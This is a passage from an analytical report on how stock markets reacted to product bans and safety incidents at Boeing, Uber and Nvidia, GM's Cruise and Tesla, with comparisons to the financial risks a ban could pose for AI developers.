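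According to *Regulators found high risk for 2nd Boeing 737 MAX crash* (Reeves, 2019), *The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 31 July 2019 that the FAA had privately found a high risk of another emergency. The estimate of 15 crashes became public at a congressional hearing on 11 December 2019, nine months after the MAX was grounded.

Boeing had better information than its shareholders. According to Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019), the FAA shared its report with the company, and the risk was substantially greater than either had said publicly. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or Boeing's customers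 about the result.

It is unclear whether the estimate would have changed the share price if it had leaked in December 2018, because the 15 crashes were spread over decades of flying by a fleet that mostly did not exist yet. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes come to about one per 9,400 aircraft-years of service. Between the two accidents, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and completed only about 113 aircraft-years.

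By the FAA's numbers, the chance of a second crash in that period was therefore about 1.2%. It would be about 2.4% if the fleet grew slowly and averaged only 2,400 aircraft over the 30 years. Even if a second crash made a ban certain, a 1.2% chance of losing 14% is an expected loss of about 70 cents a share.

The weak point is the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope, which the committee thought far too optimistic given what had happened to Boeing's own test pilot. If one crew in ten had failed, the chance of a second crash before 10 March would have been about 11%, and the fair discount about $6.50 a share. But an FAA spokesman argued that such analyses tend to overstate risk.

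The lack of a visible discount before the second crash is consistent with the public information, and even with the regulator's private estimate, so it doesn't show that investors were careless. Investors didn't know the simulator result, and a share price can't reflect a test that a company keeps secret unless someone who knows about it trades on it or discloses it.

### The loss in value and the costs Boeing reported

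In its 2019 results, published in January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion. About $8.3 billion was compensation to airlines, $6.3 billion was the added cost of building the aircraft more slowly, and $4 billion was the cost of idle or nearly idle factories. *Impacto dos Recentes Incidentes de Segurança da Boeing no Mercado Bolsista* (Ferreira, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Madeira, gives a total of more than $20 billion, including cancelled orders.

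The three-day abnormal loss of about $33 billion is more than one and a half times the figure Boeing reported. It looked even more excessive at the time. Fitzmaurice and McSorley cite a *Wall Street Journal* forecast that the accidents would cost Boeing under $5 billion, less than half of what its shares lost on 11 March alone.

Investors may have overreacted and turned out to be right only because the ban lasted ten times longer than the optimists expected. Or they may have priced in a range of outcomes, with a short grounding the most likely and a very long one the most expensive, as well as sales lost to Airbus, which no list of costs includes. Prices alone can't show which explanation is right. Knowing how long investors expected the ban to last would help, and the best available evidence, analysts' comments, suggests a few weeks or months.

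Lenders also saw more risk in Boeing. Shivdas reports that its bonds lost value relative to government debt on 11 March and that the price of insurance against a Boeing default rose sharply. Almost none of the $18.6 billion was for the victims. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing agreed to a $500 million fund for the families of the 346 people who died, alongside $1.77 billion for airlines. By these figures, the grounding cost shareholders much more than the fatal crashes did, as one would expect when owners don't bear most of the harm their company does to others.

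### Airlines, suppliers and Airbus

A ban on a product also hurts the firms that have built their business on it. Shares in Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the MAX's fuselages, fell 4% on 11 March 2019 (CNN, 2019). Safran, which makes the engines in a joint venture with General Electric, fell 1.7%. Southwest Airlines, the largest operator of the MAX 8, fell 0.3%, and Airbus rose 1.3%. These are raw returns on a day when the US market rose 1.5%, so Southwest trailed the market by 1.8 percentage points, and the competitive effect on Airbus was small at best.

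Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin (2021), in *Guilt through association*, studied 19 airlines between January 2016 and February 2020. They modelled each airline's daily return using its own recent returns, movements in the wider market and the aviation sector, and the tone of 255,035 tweets about Boeing, and let volatility change over time. They tested whether returns were unusually low in the 20 days after each crash.

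After the second crash, five of the eight airlines with all-Boeing fleets had significantly lower returns (at the 10% level or better). Among the 11 airlines with mixed fleets, only Icelandair did, and China Eastern's returns were higher. The study concludes that airlines without varied fleets also had no protection for their reputations.

The direction is plausible, but the numbers should be treated with caution. The estimate for Southwest is −1.99% a day, which over 20 days would compound to a loss of about a third. Southwest's shares fell far less than that, so the figure is probably an error or a quirk of the model. Cioroianu and colleagues say that, because they run so many tests, a result should count only at the 0.1% level. Judging by the standard errors they report, the only effects of the second crash that meet this threshold are Southwest's loss and China Eastern's gain. The paper's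 description of its variables still mentions cryptocurrency returns and COVID-19 sentiment, apparently left over from other work.

*The 2018/19 Boeing 737 Max crashes* (Witting, 2020), a master's thesis, uses an ordinary event study and finds negative reactions among both airlines and manufacturers. It groups Boeing and Airbus together as manufacturers, so Boeing's large loss could make the group's reaction negative even if Airbus gained.

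### The incidents of 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded about 170 MAX 9s, and it let them fly again later that month after inspections. Smaller incidents with Boeing aircraft followed, and the press covered them closely.

*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) is an event study of eight Boeing events from the first half of 2024. Seven were incidents in flight or on the ground, and one was a report by US accident investigators. Boeing's average cumulative abnormal return was −3.69% over the window [-1,+1] and −6.30% over [-1,+5]. Over the same windows, Airbus averaged 2.11% and 3.86%, and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer averaged 2.50% and 3.64%. For the door incident alone, Boeing's return was −5.95% over the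 shorter window and −10.95% over the longer one.

The 55 airlines in the study had no significant reaction as a group. Those with an above-average share of Boeing aircraft lost 1.47%, while the others gained 1.15%.

The pattern across manufacturers is what a competitive effect should look like, since investors seem to have blamed Boeing and not flying in general. The size and certainty of the effect are harder to accept, for several reasons:

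- Three of the eight events fell on 7, 8 and 11 March, which were consecutive trading days, so their windows overlap and count some of the same losses up to three times. Cró and colleagues use tests meant to correct for overlap, but these can't turn one bad week into three independent pieces of evidence.
- Other bad news came out in that week. On 11 March the press reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA audit of MAX production, which probably mattered more to investors than the incident Cró and colleagues assign to that day, a sudden dive by a 787 on its way to Auckland.
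- Every one of the eight events has a significant fall for Boeing and a significant rise for both rivals in the three-day window. Real samples are seldom so tidy.
- The smallest of the falls is 1.30% over three days, which they report as significant at the 5% level. For that to be right, Boeing's daily residual volatility would have to be below 0.4%, less than a quarter of its level in 2018 and 2019.

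Ferreira's thesis is a useful check, particularly because Cró's co-author António Miguel Martins supervised it. It covers nine other Boeing incidents between January and July 2024, and estimates normal returns from 180 trading days, compared with the 30 used by Cró and colleagues. Over the [-1,+1] window, Boeing's shares fell after six incidents and rose after three, averaging a change of about −0.6%. None of the nine reactions is significant at the 5% level in a standard test. In a second test, based on the ranking of returns, two are significant, and both are rises.

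Most of the incidents in Ferreira's study were minor, such as a burst tyre or an engine failure on an older aircraft, where the airline's maintenance may be at fault, so a weaker reaction is reasonable. The two studies suggest that investors reacted strongly to the door incident, which led to a grounding, and to news that regulators had found systemic problems. There is little reliable evidence that they reacted to each further mishap.

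### The 787 battery grounding of 2013

Regulators had grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, worldwide six years before the MAX grounding. In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later a battery fault forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 that evening, 16 January, and regulators elsewhere followed. The ban lasted until April.

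Boeing's shares fell 3.4% on 16 January, when the S&P 500 was flat, and gained about 1% the day after the order. When the ban ended, the shares were about a fifth higher than before it began. A researcher would struggle to detect the ban's effect on the share price, because the fall on the 16th is right at the threshold for detecting a one-day move.

The legal orders grounding the 787 and the MAX were similar, but the losses were very different. No one had died on the 787, airlines were flying only 50 of them, and Boeing kept building the aircraft while it redesigned the battery. When the MAX was grounded in March 2019, its fleet was almost eight times as large and 346 people had died. Investors had also recently seen the 787 grounding end within months with no visible damage to Boeing's share price, which may help explain why so many expected the MAX to return quickly.

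A crash doesn't always lead to a ban, even for the same manufacturer. Regulators did not ground the Boeing 787 after an Air India 787 crashed in June 2025. Boeing's shares fell about 5% after the crash, and Fortune (2025) noted the end of a rally that had begun in April.

### How far an aircraft maker resembles an AI developer

Boeing's situation was close in some respects to one that an AI developer with one main family of models could face. The MAX's fault was in software, Boeing's own tests contained a warning that outsiders couldn't see, and much of the company's expected profit depended on a single product line.

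Boeing differs from AI developers most in how easily its customers can leave. Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large passenger jets. Fitzmaurice and McSorley note that airlines pay up to 30% of the price in advance, and that an airline switching to Airbus would have had to wait at least three years. Most of Boeing's orders therefore survived a ban of 20 months. A business that uses an AI model over the internet can often move to one of several competitors within days. An AI developer would probably lose far more of its customers in a ban of the same length, and its rivals' shares should rise by more than the 1.3% that Airbus gained.

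Speed can also help an AI developer. Boeing needed regulators to approve new software, new pilot training and changes to hundreds of parked aircraft. An AI company can replace a model for all its online users in a day, and most release a new one every few months anyway, so a ban on one version might cost little if the authorities accept the next. The cost depends largely on whether the ban covers a particular model or the company's whole method of building models.

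The risk of a disaster is harder to estimate for AI than for aircraft. The FAA could estimate crash risk by multiplying the failure rate of a sensor by the number of flights and the share of crews likely to make a mistake. Its estimate was probably too low, but investors and officials could debate it once it became public. Nobody has a similar formula for the chance that an AI model causes a disaster, so investors have less information about the risk, and regulators have less evidence to cite when they decide whether to act.

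Boeing also had what Fitzmaurice and McSorley call a close relationship with the US government and the FAA, which kept the MAX flying in the United States while other countries grounded it. That protected Boeing's shareholders for only two days, because the share price fell on the foreign bans and did not fall further when the FAA acted. AI companies also sell in dozens of countries, so the relevant date for studying a ban on one of them is that of the first order from any large market.

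## Single-case evidence: the Uber death of 2018 and the Cruise suspension of 2023

The best-known bans on driverless cars, Arizona's on Uber in 2018 and California's on Cruise in 2023, applied to developers that had no share price of their own. Researchers therefore have to look at suppliers, owners and private valuations, whereas the 737 MAX bans applied to the main product of a listed company, Boeing. Tesla is listed and its driver-assistance system has a record of fatal crashes, but no US regulator has banned that system.

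### The Uber crash and Nvidia's shares

At about 10 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber with a test driver behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto the next day, as Korosec reported in *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident* (2018). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's permission to test in the state on Monday 26 March.

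The ban had little immediate effect on Uber because its cars had already been off the road for a week. In May, Uber closed its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers, according to Pullen's *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (2018). Uber had no listed shares, so most discussion of the market's reaction has been about Nvidia, a chipmaker that had a partnership with Uber and told investors that driverless cars would be a large future market.

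On 27 March 2018, Nvidia said it had stopped testing self-driving cars on public roads worldwide, though no government had ordered it to. Its shares closed down 7.8% at $225.52, a loss of more than $11 billion in market value, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018).

The timing suggests that Nvidia's announcement at least triggered the fall in its shares. Sage and Rai reported for Reuters during the trading day that the shares had "reversed course" after the news and were down 4%. By 2.44 p.m. in New York they were down 6.6%, after falling as much as 7.7%, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Declines After Suspending Self-Driving Car Testing*.

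The wider market also turned from gains to losses that afternoon. The S&P 500 closed down 1.7%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which holds more technology companies, fell 2.9%. Facebook fell about 5% and Twitter about 12%, though neither had anything to do with cars. Alphabet, which owns the driverless-car developer Waymo, lost about 4.5%. Tesla lost about 8%, but TechPowerUp noted that federal accident investigators had just opened an inquiry into a crash involving one of its cars.

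The rest of the month was also bad for technology shares. On the weekend of the Tempe crash, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's shares fell about 7% on Monday 19 March, the first day investors could react to Herzberg's death. On 22 March President Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods, and the S&P 500 fell 2.5%.

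Nvidia's shares fell 12% in the eight trading days from the accident to the close on Wednesday 28 March, Dan Gallagher wrote in *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Electronic Design. The table splits that loss into the day of Nvidia's announcement and the other seven days. The calculation assumes a beta of 1.5 and a residual volatility of 2.5% a day, which are plausible values for Nvidia at the time.

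| Period | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Predicted for Nvidia | Abnormal return | Threshold for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | −7.8% | −1.7% | −2.6% | −5.2% | 4.9% |
| The other seven trading days | −4.6% | −3.7% | −5.5% | +0.9% | 13.0% |
| All eight days, 19 to 28 March | −12% | −5.3% | −8.0% | −4.0% | 13.9% |

In such a market, a volatile technology share would have lost two-thirds of the 12% that Gallagher reported anyway. Excluding 27 March, Nvidia did slightly better than the model predicts, so there is no sign that investors marked it down for the death itself. The effect of Arizona's ban is harder to judge. If traders learned of it after Monday's close, they could first react on Tuesday, but Nvidia's shares were not falling that day until the company made its own announcement.

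That leaves an abnormal return of about −5% on one afternoon, a loss of more than $7 billion, which barely passes the test. With a beta of 2, the abnormal return would be −4.4% and would fail the test.

Lost sales do not easily explain the $7 billion loss. Nvidia's automotive revenue in the previous quarter was $132 million, mostly from in-car entertainment systems and development contracts, so the loss equals about 14 years of automotive revenue at that rate. Kinngai Chan, an analyst at Summit Insight Group, did not expect the halt to hurt earnings but worried about the valuation. Nvidia traded at nearly 38 times expected earnings, about twice the figure for similar companies, and a delay to driverless cars would make that harder to justify. The shares had also gained 26% since the start of the year, so many investors had profits to protect.

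Nvidia's link to Uber was also weaker than it had seemed. On Wednesday evening its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Uber did not use Nvidia's self-driving system. According to The Drive's *Nvidia CEO Distances His Company From Uber After Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash*, Uber bought Nvidia's chips but developed its own sensing and driving technology. If investors had sold because they thought Nvidia's software might be at fault, the shares should have recovered once they learned that it was not involved. On Thursday Nvidia rose nearly 5%, against 1.4% for the S&P 500, an abnormal gain of about 2.6%, or half of Tuesday's loss. The gain fits that explanation, but moves of that size are ordinary for Nvidia.

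Only one afternoon's share-price fall can reasonably be traced to the crash, and only indirectly. It came after a listed company decided to stop its own tests, which may have led investors to expect the whole industry to slow down. The fall provides very little evidence of how they viewed the chance of a government ban.

### What private investors paid for Uber's driverless unit

Investors did not put a price on Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, until 13 months after the crash. In April 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and the SoftBank Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion including the new money (Toyota 2019). Toyota had also invested $500 million in Uber itself in August 2018, five months after Herzberg's death. Uber had resumed testing in Pittsburgh and other cities in December 2018, before the deal, according to Smart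 Cities Dive.

Nobody had published a separate value for the unit before the crash, so these deals can't show how much value it lost, only that a fatal accident and a state ban had not made it worthless. The deals are also a selected sample, since investors who had lost faith in the project did not buy.

The valuation also helps estimate how Uber's shares would have reacted if the company had been listed at the time. Press reports before the listing suggested that Uber might be worth up to $120 billion, which would make the unit 6% of the company. An accident that halved the unit's value would have lowered Uber's shares by 3%. A fall of that size is barely detectable in a share with a volatility of 1.5% a day, and Uber's shares would probably have been more volatile.

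Uber handed its self-driving unit to the driverless-car start-up Aurora in December 2020 in return for a stake in the start-up. Fortune (2020) reported that SoftBank, the venture capital firm Benchmark and other investors had privately pressed Uber's chief executive for months to reconsider the project because it was expensive and far from finished. The crash had delayed the project, but Uber was also trying to make a profit in 2021 and was cutting other costly ventures.

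### What regulators knew about Cruise, and when

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed officials ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV heard about it from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the whole video.

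On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run a commercial service and to test cars without a driver, mainly because it said the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

For three weeks, investors knew about an accident that a human driver had started, but not about the part that led to the ban. The DMV knew about that part by 13 October, and Cruise could have known from the start. Similarly, in late 2018 Boeing and its regulator had information about the danger that shareholders lacked. The public had some warning of stricter regulation, because in August the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine.

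Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere. It had 400 cars in San Francisco and another 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix, according to Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. The ban applied only in California, but it covered two-thirds of the fleet and led Cruise to withdraw the rest. Reilly Brennan, a venture capitalist who invests in transport, told them that in this industry each company's successes are its own while "all failures are shared as a group". This is a prediction of contagion, but investors could not easily test it because Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, was also a small part of a very large company.

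### General Motors on the day of the suspension

Shares of General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, were down about 1.6% on the afternoon of the suspension. Several other things happened to GM that day, so this modest fall may not be a reliable measure of the market's reaction to the ban.

GM had reported quarterly profit per share above forecasts that morning, but it withdrew its profit guidance for the year and cut its near-term plans for electric cars, citing the cost of strikes by the United Auto Workers union. Its shares were up 1.6% before the market opened, according to BusinessLIVE's *GM withdraws guidance for 2023 profit* (2023). At 10 a.m. the union called 5,000 more workers out on strike at GM's factory in Arlington, Texas, which builds some of the company's most profitable vehicles. GM had put the cost of the strike at about $200 million a week, according to Wayne State University's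 *UAW expands strike to profitable GM Arlington Assembly plant in Texas*.

GM's shares were slightly down on the day by 10.31 a.m., according to Khan's *General Motors removes guidance as it continues to negotiate with UAW* (2023). News of the suspension came hours later. Hull and Welch's *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (2023) is timestamped 2.03 p.m., four minutes before Krisher's *The same day GM posted a $3 billion quarterly profit* (2023), an Associated Press story about the walkout.

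GM's shares had therefore already lost their pre-market gain when investors heard about Cruise, so the ban can't explain that loss. At most, it explains the further fall from just below zero to −1.6%, or about 1.5 percentage points. GM's market value was then about $40 billion, so that fall was worth about $600 million, which is also the cost of three more weeks of the strike. Only intraday prices could separate the effect of the suspension from that of the walkout about four hours earlier.

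GM's fall over the whole day is also too small to be statistically significant. The S&P 500 rose 0.7% that day (Quartz, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 10/24/2023*, 2023). Assuming a beta of 1, GM's abnormal return was about −2.3%, smaller than the 2.9% move needed for significance if the share's daily volatility is 1.5%.

### How large the reaction could have been

A small unit can lose most of its value without visibly moving its parent's shares, so a small move in GM's shares is poor evidence that Cruise lost little value, unless Cruise made up a large part of GM's value. Estimates of Cruise's value differ very widely.

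- In early 2021 investors including Microsoft bought shares in Cruise at a price that valued it at $30 billion.
- In March 2022 GM bought the SoftBank Vision Fund's stake in Cruise for $2.1 billion, as GM (2022) announced, and so came to own 80% of the company, according to Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank's $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise*. GM already had a majority, so it bought less than 30%, and the price implies that Cruise was worth more than $7 billion.
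- In December 2024 the investment bank Morgan Stanley said that most investors had given GM no credit for any positive value in Cruise, as TheFly's *Most investors did not give GM credit for value of Cruise* reported.

The table converts each estimate into a predicted fall in GM's share price, assuming that GM owned 80% of Cruise, that GM was worth $40 billion and that the ban halved Cruise's value. Cruise's internal share price did roughly halve over the following months.

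| Value of Cruise | GM's stake as a share of GM's value | Fall in GM's shares |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (2021 funding round) | 60% | 30% |
| More than $7 billion (2022 purchase) | More than 14% | More than 7% |
| Nothing (Morgan Stanley) | 0% | 0% |

The first row is not a realistic guide to GM's shares, because it would leave $16 billion for the rest of GM, which was earning nearly $10 billion a year after tax, according to figures that Asymmetric Investing compiled. The second row predicts an easily visible fall, which did not happen. If Cruise caused the whole 1.5-point slide and lost half its value, GM's stake in Cruise was worth only about 3% of GM, or $1.2 billion, before the slide. GM had paid $2.1 billion for SoftBank's minority stake 19 months earlier.

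Some investors clearly believed in Cruise in 2023, and Morgan Stanley's comment that investors never had came after a year of bad news. Fortune (2023) described Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as a constant presence on GM's calls with investors, and said the well-known fund manager Cathie Wood had bought GM shares to gain exposure to Cruise. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

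Investors may also have expected the suspension to be short. Cruise still had its cars in Texas and Arizona that afternoon, it could keep testing in California with safety drivers, and the DMV had told it how to apply for reinstatement. Few would have expected the company to close its taxi business without ever resuming commercial service in San Francisco.

Some investors may have welcomed the ban. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, so a ban that forced GM to spend less on it would be good news for investors who expected it never to make money. In GM's share price, their reaction could offset the disappointment of investors who had hoped for more. GM's shares were up 5.5% by early afternoon on the day in December 2023 when Cruise dismissed 24% of its staff, according to BNN Bloomberg. The Federal Reserve had signalled the day before that it would cut interest rates,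 which helps companies whose customers buy on credit, so the job cuts probably explain only part of the rise.

### Cruise's internal share price

Cruise paid its staff partly in shares. GM bought some of these back, and an outside firm estimated the share price every quarter.

That price was slow to respond. Staff received shares at the old valuation on 15 October 2023, nearly two weeks after the accident and two days after the DMV received the full video. Cruise suspended the buybacks in mid-November. Vogt told staff that recent events had "materially changed the situation that existed at the time of the last valuation", according to Reuters' *GM's Cruise suspends its employee equity program* (2023). Reuters also reported that some employees then faced tax bills on shares they could not sell.

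The new estimate of Cruise's value came at the end of February 2024. It was $11.80 a share, down 51% from $24.27 a quarter earlier, as Bensinger reported in *Exclusive-GM's Cruise valuation slashed by more than half, adding to woes* (2024). This fall is the nearest thing to a direct measure of the ban's effect on Cruise.

The figure is still not a clean measure of the ban's effect. During that quarter Vogt and other senior staff left, Cruise cut a quarter of its jobs, GM cut about $1 billion from Cruise's annual budget, and a report on the accident presented evidence that executives had withheld important data from regulators, the press and the public. The ban led to most of this, but the concealment would have reduced Cruise's value somewhat even if the DMV had let the cars run. The figure is also an estimate, not a traded price. Apple had cancelled its car project that same week, so the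 outlook for the industry had worsened too.

If Cruise was worth $7 billion or more beforehand, the 51% fall in its value amounted to several billion dollars. GM's shareholders never lost that much in one day. The bad news came out gradually over four months, some of it in emails to staff, and each piece was too small to visibly move the share price of a company that sells millions of trucks and cars.

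### GM's exit from robotaxis

GM ended its robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, after the market closed. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Harrison's *GM Pulls the Plug on Cruise* (2024). Earlier that year it had said it might bring in outside investors, as Mathews noted in *General Motors has sliced Cruise's budget by $1B* (2024). Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reports that some investors were interested, but that GM decided developing the business would cost more than it wanted to spend.

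GM's shares rose 3% in after-hours trading but closed down 1.3% the next day (Eckert and Shepardson, 2024, *Wall Street mostly upbeat on GM's decision to pull the plug*). The S&P 500 rose about 0.8% that day, so the abnormal return was about −2%. Like the move after the suspension, that is within the range of an ordinary day.

Analysts explained the share-price move in different ways. Garrett Nelson of CFRA Research called the decision a step in the right direction, because investors were losing patience with the spending, but also "a black eye for the credibility of GM management". Morgan Stanley expected investors to welcome an end to the losses. *General Motors makes a U-turn on Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), on the investor site Briefing.com, attributed the early rise to the cost savings and the later fall to the loss of a business that might one day have been very large.

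The size of the savings gives a rough check on these accounts. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year and was on course to earn $14 billion to $15 billion before interest and tax. If investors had valued the savings like the rest of GM's profits, the shares should have risen by about 7%. They never rose by more than about 3%, and ended lower. Either investors had long expected GM to stop the spending, or they thought it was giving up something worth nearly as much as the savings. The first seems more likely, since GM had already cut Cruise's budget and had been looking for others to share the cost, but the share price doesn't rule out the second.

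It is also unclear how much the ban contributed to the exit. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told reporters that the company "didn't build the right relationships with our regulators" and that it had expected to put its cars on the road faster. A month earlier, according to Eckert and Shepardson, Cruise had admitted trying to sway federal investigators with a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. But Waymo was also losing billions of dollars a year, and its owner could afford the losses far more easily than GM could. Barclays concluded that a robotaxi business needs an owner "with deep pockets". GM might have given up on Cruise a few years later even if Cruise's safety record had been perfect.

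Microsoft, which had bought into Cruise at the 2021 valuation, said it would write off about $800 million. That was about 0.02% of Microsoft's market value at the time, too little for any event study to detect. Event studies of the big technology companies that invest in AI developers would have the same problem.

GM's shares were up 45% for 2024 when it closed Cruise, mostly because its trucks and ordinary cars were selling well. The share price alone would not have revealed that GM had just abandoned a project it had once valued in the tens of billions of dollars.

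### Tesla: damages and a listed share price

Tesla is the closest publicly traded equivalent to a driverless-car developer. It sells ordinary cars, but much of its value depends on the expectation that they will eventually drive themselves. Its Autopilot system steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, and Full Self-Driving is a more ambitious version. A ban on either would threaten a far larger share of Tesla's value than the Cruise suspension did of GM's.

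Most of the news since 2025 has been about damages. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been distracted by his phone. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million: $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Reuters, 2025). It was the first time a jury had put part of the blame for such a crash on Tesla (Axios, *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*).

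Tesla's shares fell 1.8% that day. Barron's' *More Self-Driving Controversy Isn't Bad For Tesla. It's Bad For Everyone* compares this with a 1.6% fall in the S&P 500, which followed poor employment figures and new tariffs, and falls of 2.3% for Ford, 1.5% for GM and 1.4% for Alphabet. Tesla's shares usually move more than the market, so its abnormal return was probably above zero. There was no contagion to other carmakers either, although the verdict exposed them to similar claims.

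The $243 million verdict was too small to matter, at about 0.02% of Tesla's value of nearly $1 trillion. It could have mattered as a signal about other lawsuits, which have since multiplied. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the total that plaintiffs are claiming over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving at $14.5 billion. That is less than 1.5% of Tesla's market value, which has since passed $1 trillion. If investors learned in one morning that Tesla had to pay the full amount, the stock would fall by less than it moves on many ordinary days.

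In February 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Fintool's *Tesla Loses $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Appeal* (2026) reported that Tesla's shares closed almost unchanged that day at $411.82, while a Supreme Court ruling on tariffs took most of the attention. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out or reduce the award, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

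Tesla has been settling other cases before they reach a jury. In June it settled a suit over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving (DaSilva, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*, 2026). In September it settled another over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). The terms of the September settlement are confidential, so investors can't use it to estimate what the remaining cases will cost.

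### Tesla and the threat of a ban

Investigations and licensing disputes bear more directly on the risk of a ban. The table lists three occasions when officials acted or threatened to act against Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

| First trading day | News | Tesla's shares | The wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2016 | Federal regulators investigate the first death on Autopilot | About −2% before the opening, about +2% at the close | Slightly up |
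| 17 December 2025 | California threatens to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars | −4.6% | S&P 500 down 1.2% |
| 23 June 2026 | Federal regulators investigate a fatal crash in Texas | −4.8% by midday | Technology shares falling sharply |

The 2016 investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covered 25,000 cars. Joseph Spak, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, called the death a "headline risk" more than a real one, according to Reuters' *Tesla Shares Aren't Slipping as Bad as Expected After Autopilot Fatality* (2016). Tesla's shares had more than recovered by the close of trading. Spak turned out to be right, since regulators closed the investigation six months later without finding a defect.

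Of the three threats, only California's specified a ban and its length. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV permanently set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to change its marketing before the sales suspension would take effect, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

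Webull reported that Tesla's shares rose 3.07% to a record that day "despite this regulatory headwind". But most traders probably heard about the ruling only after the close, so 17 December is the better day to examine. Tesla fell 4.6% that day, while the market fell 1.2%. If Tesla's beta is about 2, the market's fall accounts for 2.4 points of Tesla's. The remaining 2.2 points are well below the 5.9% needed for statistical significance at the 5% level, assuming a daily volatility of 3%.

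The threat should not have cost Tesla much either. If a tenth of its sales are in California, a 30-day halt would affect about 0.8% of a year's sales, and many buyers would have waited. Tesla could also avoid the ban by changing a name, and it did so. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that sales could continue, as Bloomberg's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reported. A favourable decision is usually a good test of whether investors had allowed for a ban, but this ban was so small and easy to avoid that even a perfectly informed market would hardly have moved.

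The Texas investigation could have mattered more, because it concerned the software behind Tesla's planned robotaxis. A Model 3 had crashed into a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver said the automated system was on. StockStory's *Why Tesla (TSLA) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026) attributed the 4.8% fall to the investigation and a continuing sell-off in technology and AI shares, but did not separate their effects. The fall reduced Tesla's market value by more than $50 billion, over three times the total plaintiffs were claiming from the company. If even a third of it was due to the investigation, investors were far more worried about the software's future than about lawsuits.

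Tesla said at once that the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor, and accident investigators later found that this had overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Investors who sold on 23 June because they believed the driver's account were reacting to a risk that the evidence soon reduced. Regulators may face the same problem when they decide whether to ban an AI product in the first days after an accident, since the first account of what the software did can be wrong.

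## Single-case evidence: AI model controversies at listed companies

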